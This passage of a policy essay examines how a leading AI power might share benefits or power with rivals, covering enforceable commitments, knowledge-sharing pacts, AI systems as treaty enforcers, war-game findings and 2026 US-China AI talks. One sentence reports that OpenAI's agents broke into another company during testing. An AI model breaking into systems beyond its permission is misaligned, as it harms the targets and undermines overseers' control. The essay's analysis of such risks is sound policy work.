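Benefit-sharing means that a leading AI power gives others money, access to models or other gains, often in exchange for commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, distinguishes it from power-sharing, which significantly changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. The essay argues that benefits may be enough to bring friendly countries into an agreement on AI safety. But persuading China to give up its most advanced AI work would probably require sharing power, because China would otherwise fear that the United States would break the deal and keep everything.

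The table applies two tests to shares that a winner might offer.

| Share | Can the winner take it back? | Does it help a rival catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, at any time | A little |
| Yearly payments | Yes, by stopping them | Yes, if the rival spends them on AI |
| Published medical cures | No | Hardly |
| Advanced chips | Hardly, unless it can disable them remotely | Yes |
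| A vote on how to use the AI | Only by breaking the rules | Indirectly |
| Model weights | No | Yes, a great deal |

The safest ways for the winner to share AI's benefits tend to reassure the loser least. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations old, slowing them down, or giving access that the United States could cut off. These precautions make sense against misuse, but the winner would gain a new threat against any country that ran its hospitals and power grid on a model it could lose overnight. Published cures are the main exception, because the winner can't withdraw them and they do little for an army. They would help ordinary people a great deal, though perhaps not a government that feared for its independence.

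Donors delivered less than half of what they promised the Soviet Union and its successors in the early 1990s. Each new payment depended on politicians who had other uses for the aid money. The purchase of Russian warhead uranium was more reliable because electricity companies paid for it. An AI settlement could copy that design. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions payments set as a percentage of an index of AI profits, which would at least grow with the winner's wealth. These payments would be more dependable if companies made them directly to a fund that the losers helped to run.

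The essay also lists ways to make promises more credible, including inspections, treaties that Congress ratifies, and small steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again if the United States cheated. The winner could also place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, who would hand them to the loser if the winner broke the deal. In the example of A and B, assets worth more than 0.9 would be enough, provided that A could not seize them from the third party.

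That condition may be impossible to meet. The essay concedes that all these methods may fail as a country approaches a decisive lead, because new weapons and enormous wealth could let it break almost any commitment with few consequences. Even a false belief that a country was about to gain such a lead could stop others from signing.

### Why knowledge may work better than money

A loser may not need an outside enforcer if the deal preserves its ability to retaliate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. In the model, research progress is partly random, some new technologies harm both sides, and whoever reaches a major milestone first gains a large advantage. Under the pact, the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology in return for some of the leader's other discoveries.

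Cash payments fail in this model. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge avoids both problems, because the laggard keeps learning and can credibly threaten to rejoin the race if the sharing stops. Stafford and Trager suggest, for instance, that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If that date were always a year in the past, the laggard would never fall more than about a year behind.

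The pact depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. When being first matters a great deal and smaller advances are also valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Sometimes the gap must also be large enough. The pact can hold even with imperfect monitoring, which is encouraging because AI research is hard to inspect.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build the bomb, but only nine have. They acknowledge that American protection of allies also contributed, and that some people think civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for reactor fuel fits their theory well, but only until the last shipment, when Ukraine lost its leverage.

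A decisive lead is by definition too wide for this kind of bargain, because a laggard that could never catch up could not credibly threaten to resume racing. Such a pact could therefore prevent a decisive lead but could hardly restrain a side that already had one.

### AI systems as enforcers

A more speculative idea is to have AI systems enforce the treaty. Courts and police make contracts credible within a country, but no institution has ever been strong and trustworthy enough to do the same for rival great powers. An AI that controlled weapons might be built to follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human government can promise to do. Rivals could train it together, examine each other's systems, or share custody of its weights. AI inspectors might also confirm military facts relevant to a deal without revealing other secrets, which would help with the private information that Fearon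 identified as a cause of war.

The enforcer would only have to be better than the alternative. A government facing a surprise attack, or facing a rival that would outgun it within months, might accept a machine as enforcer despite considerable doubts about it.

But no one can yet predict how a model will behave by reading its weights, and one side could secretly sabotage a model that both had trained. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during testing, so no government has much reason to give such systems control of its missiles soon. An AI-enforced settlement could also serve leaders at the expense of their people. If the AI enforced whatever terms the rulers of a few great powers had agreed, everyone else might be stuck with those terms permanently.

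Critics also doubt that a trusted enforcer would exist in time. As AI improves, power shifts faster and the winner stands to gain more, so the fear of losing everything might lead to war before then. Supporters reply that higher stakes also put more pressure on governments to negotiate. For the idea to work, AI would have to make agreements easier more quickly than it made a decisive victory possible, and nobody has shown that it would. The agreement would also have to come first, because a country that had already won would have no need to hand its weapons to a neutral machine.

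### What players did in war games

There is no record of how governments behave when a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, but role-playing games have simulated the situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, the teams chose two policy actions and divided up their AI research without knowing what the others would do, and they could keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decided the results, and in the final stage a dice roll usually determined whether the most advanced AI was safe.

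In "quite a few games", the team or bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The attacks included cyber operations, conventional wars and, in a few games, nuclear strikes. The facilitators concluded that players felt justified in attacking because no treaty would protect their country's autonomy if the other side won, and came to see an agreement protecting both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. Although they live in Britain and the United States and hold strongly to Western values, they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if such an agreement protected Western countries.

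Agreements between the teams often failed, however. Only a few games produced a deal to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one team with substantial AI research cheated. Hurried deals near the end of a game did worst. No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of immediate safety worries, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

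These results are suggestive at best. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not count how often assurances prevented an attack, so their conclusion about autonomy is a judgement. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on its events and wrote up their own impressions, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players came mainly from groups already interested in AI risk, and nearly half the sessions were in Britain. A student playing the Chinese government also faces none of the real consequences of starting a war.

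The 1990s offer no direct support for the most alarming result, since Moscow never attacked the West as it lost the Cold War. But Soviet leaders did not think their enemy would be invincible within months. They also had thousands of nuclear warheads to protect them, and a country facing a decisive AI lead might fear losing that protection.

### The case for acting while ahead

Some people think a winner should offer its rivals as little as possible. CNAS advises Washington to keep American resources and technology from helping China develop AI, and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. But it also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China.

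This side has some good historical arguments. Germany received large foreign loans between the wars, never repaid much of the money, and then rearmed. Critics of Nunn-Lugar complained that American money left Russia with more to spend on the war in Chechnya. Wałęsa wanted Poland in NATO while Russia was too weak to object effectively, and no NATO member has been invaded since. With AI the danger could be greater, because the same model that runs a hospital might help a dictator watch every citizen.

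High oil prices did far more for Russia's recovery than Western aid, so withholding aid would not have kept Russia weak. A country behind in AI might depend on the leader's chips and discoveries much more than Russia depended on aid, so withholding them could do more to keep it weak. This is a reason for the leader to choose carefully what it shares. Medicines and payments to households strengthen a hostile government less than chips do, although they still free some of its money for other uses.

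Threatening to take everything can also hurt the leading state. In the example of A and B, if B expects no mercy later, it will fight in the first period, and A will get 1.9 instead of the 2.1 it would have had under the limit. This argument for restraint works only while B can still do serious damage. Once A's lead is decisive, its reasons for restraint have to come from its own values, its partners or its doubts about how long the lead will last.

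"Acting while it can" also covers very different policies. Attacking a rival with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic even for a much stronger country. Protecting third countries is safer, and NATO's experience suggests doing it promptly. An AI leader that promised to shield a rival's neighbours but took years to do it would repeat the mistake NATO made with Ukraine and Georgia in 2008.

### Promising before anyone has won

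The limit on the winner is easiest to agree on while either side might still win. Suppose two states each have an even chance of becoming A. With the limit of 0.7, each expects the average of 2.1 and 1.9, which is 2. Without the limit, the future loser fights and each gets 1.9. Lowering the limit to 0.65 would move 0.15 from the winner to the loser, but neither state would object before knowing which it would be, whereas a country already ahead would.

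Early promises are also easier to believe because both sides can still punish cheating, have time to test the arrangements, and want strong inspections, since either might later need them. The Baruch Plan of 1946 had none of these advantages because only one side had the bomb. The assurances about NATO in 1990 came while Moscow's bargaining power was shrinking quickly, and nobody wrote down the broadest ones.

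Even so, an early promise does not bind anyone by itself, because the eventual winner will be just as tempted to cheat. Promising early helps only if the two sides use the time to build something that will still restrain the winner later, such as shared control of the chip supply or knowledge that the loser already has.

Limiting what the winner gains may also reduce the incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing to build AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser, or when neither state is sure what it would take to win.

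A simplified calculation shows how limiting the winner's advantage weakens the incentive to race. Suppose racing raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the winner takes the whole prize, valued at 1, racing is worth 0.2, and a 15% chance of catastrophe outweighs that only if the loss from catastrophe would be more than 1.33 times the prize. If a limit makes winning worth only 0.7 more than losing, racing is worth 0.14 and the threshold falls to 0.93. The limit changes states' choices only if they believe it will hold, so the calculation gives them another reason to want an enforceable deal but doesn't make one easier to enforce.

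The best time to agree on limits for the winner may already be passing, because American companies are months ahead of Chinese ones and the two governments no longer see their chances as equal. The American government may also be overconfident. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips and the systems around them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An official who believes that has little reason to limit what the winner may take.

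### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would also give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

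Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, which call only for exchanging views on the benefits, not for sharing the benefits themselves. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

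The next round of talks was due by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. Neither side has committed to slowing AI development. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the incident channel still had no published rules, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

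Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

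The public knows about the Shenzhen understanding mainly from one side's account of a conversation, as with some of the assurances of 1990. The understanding is also easier to accept than a limit on the winner, because both countries can keep a human involved without losing their place in the race. Gilad Abiri proposed in an article for the Chinese news site Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The announced agenda does not include what a country that pulled far ahead would owe the other. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
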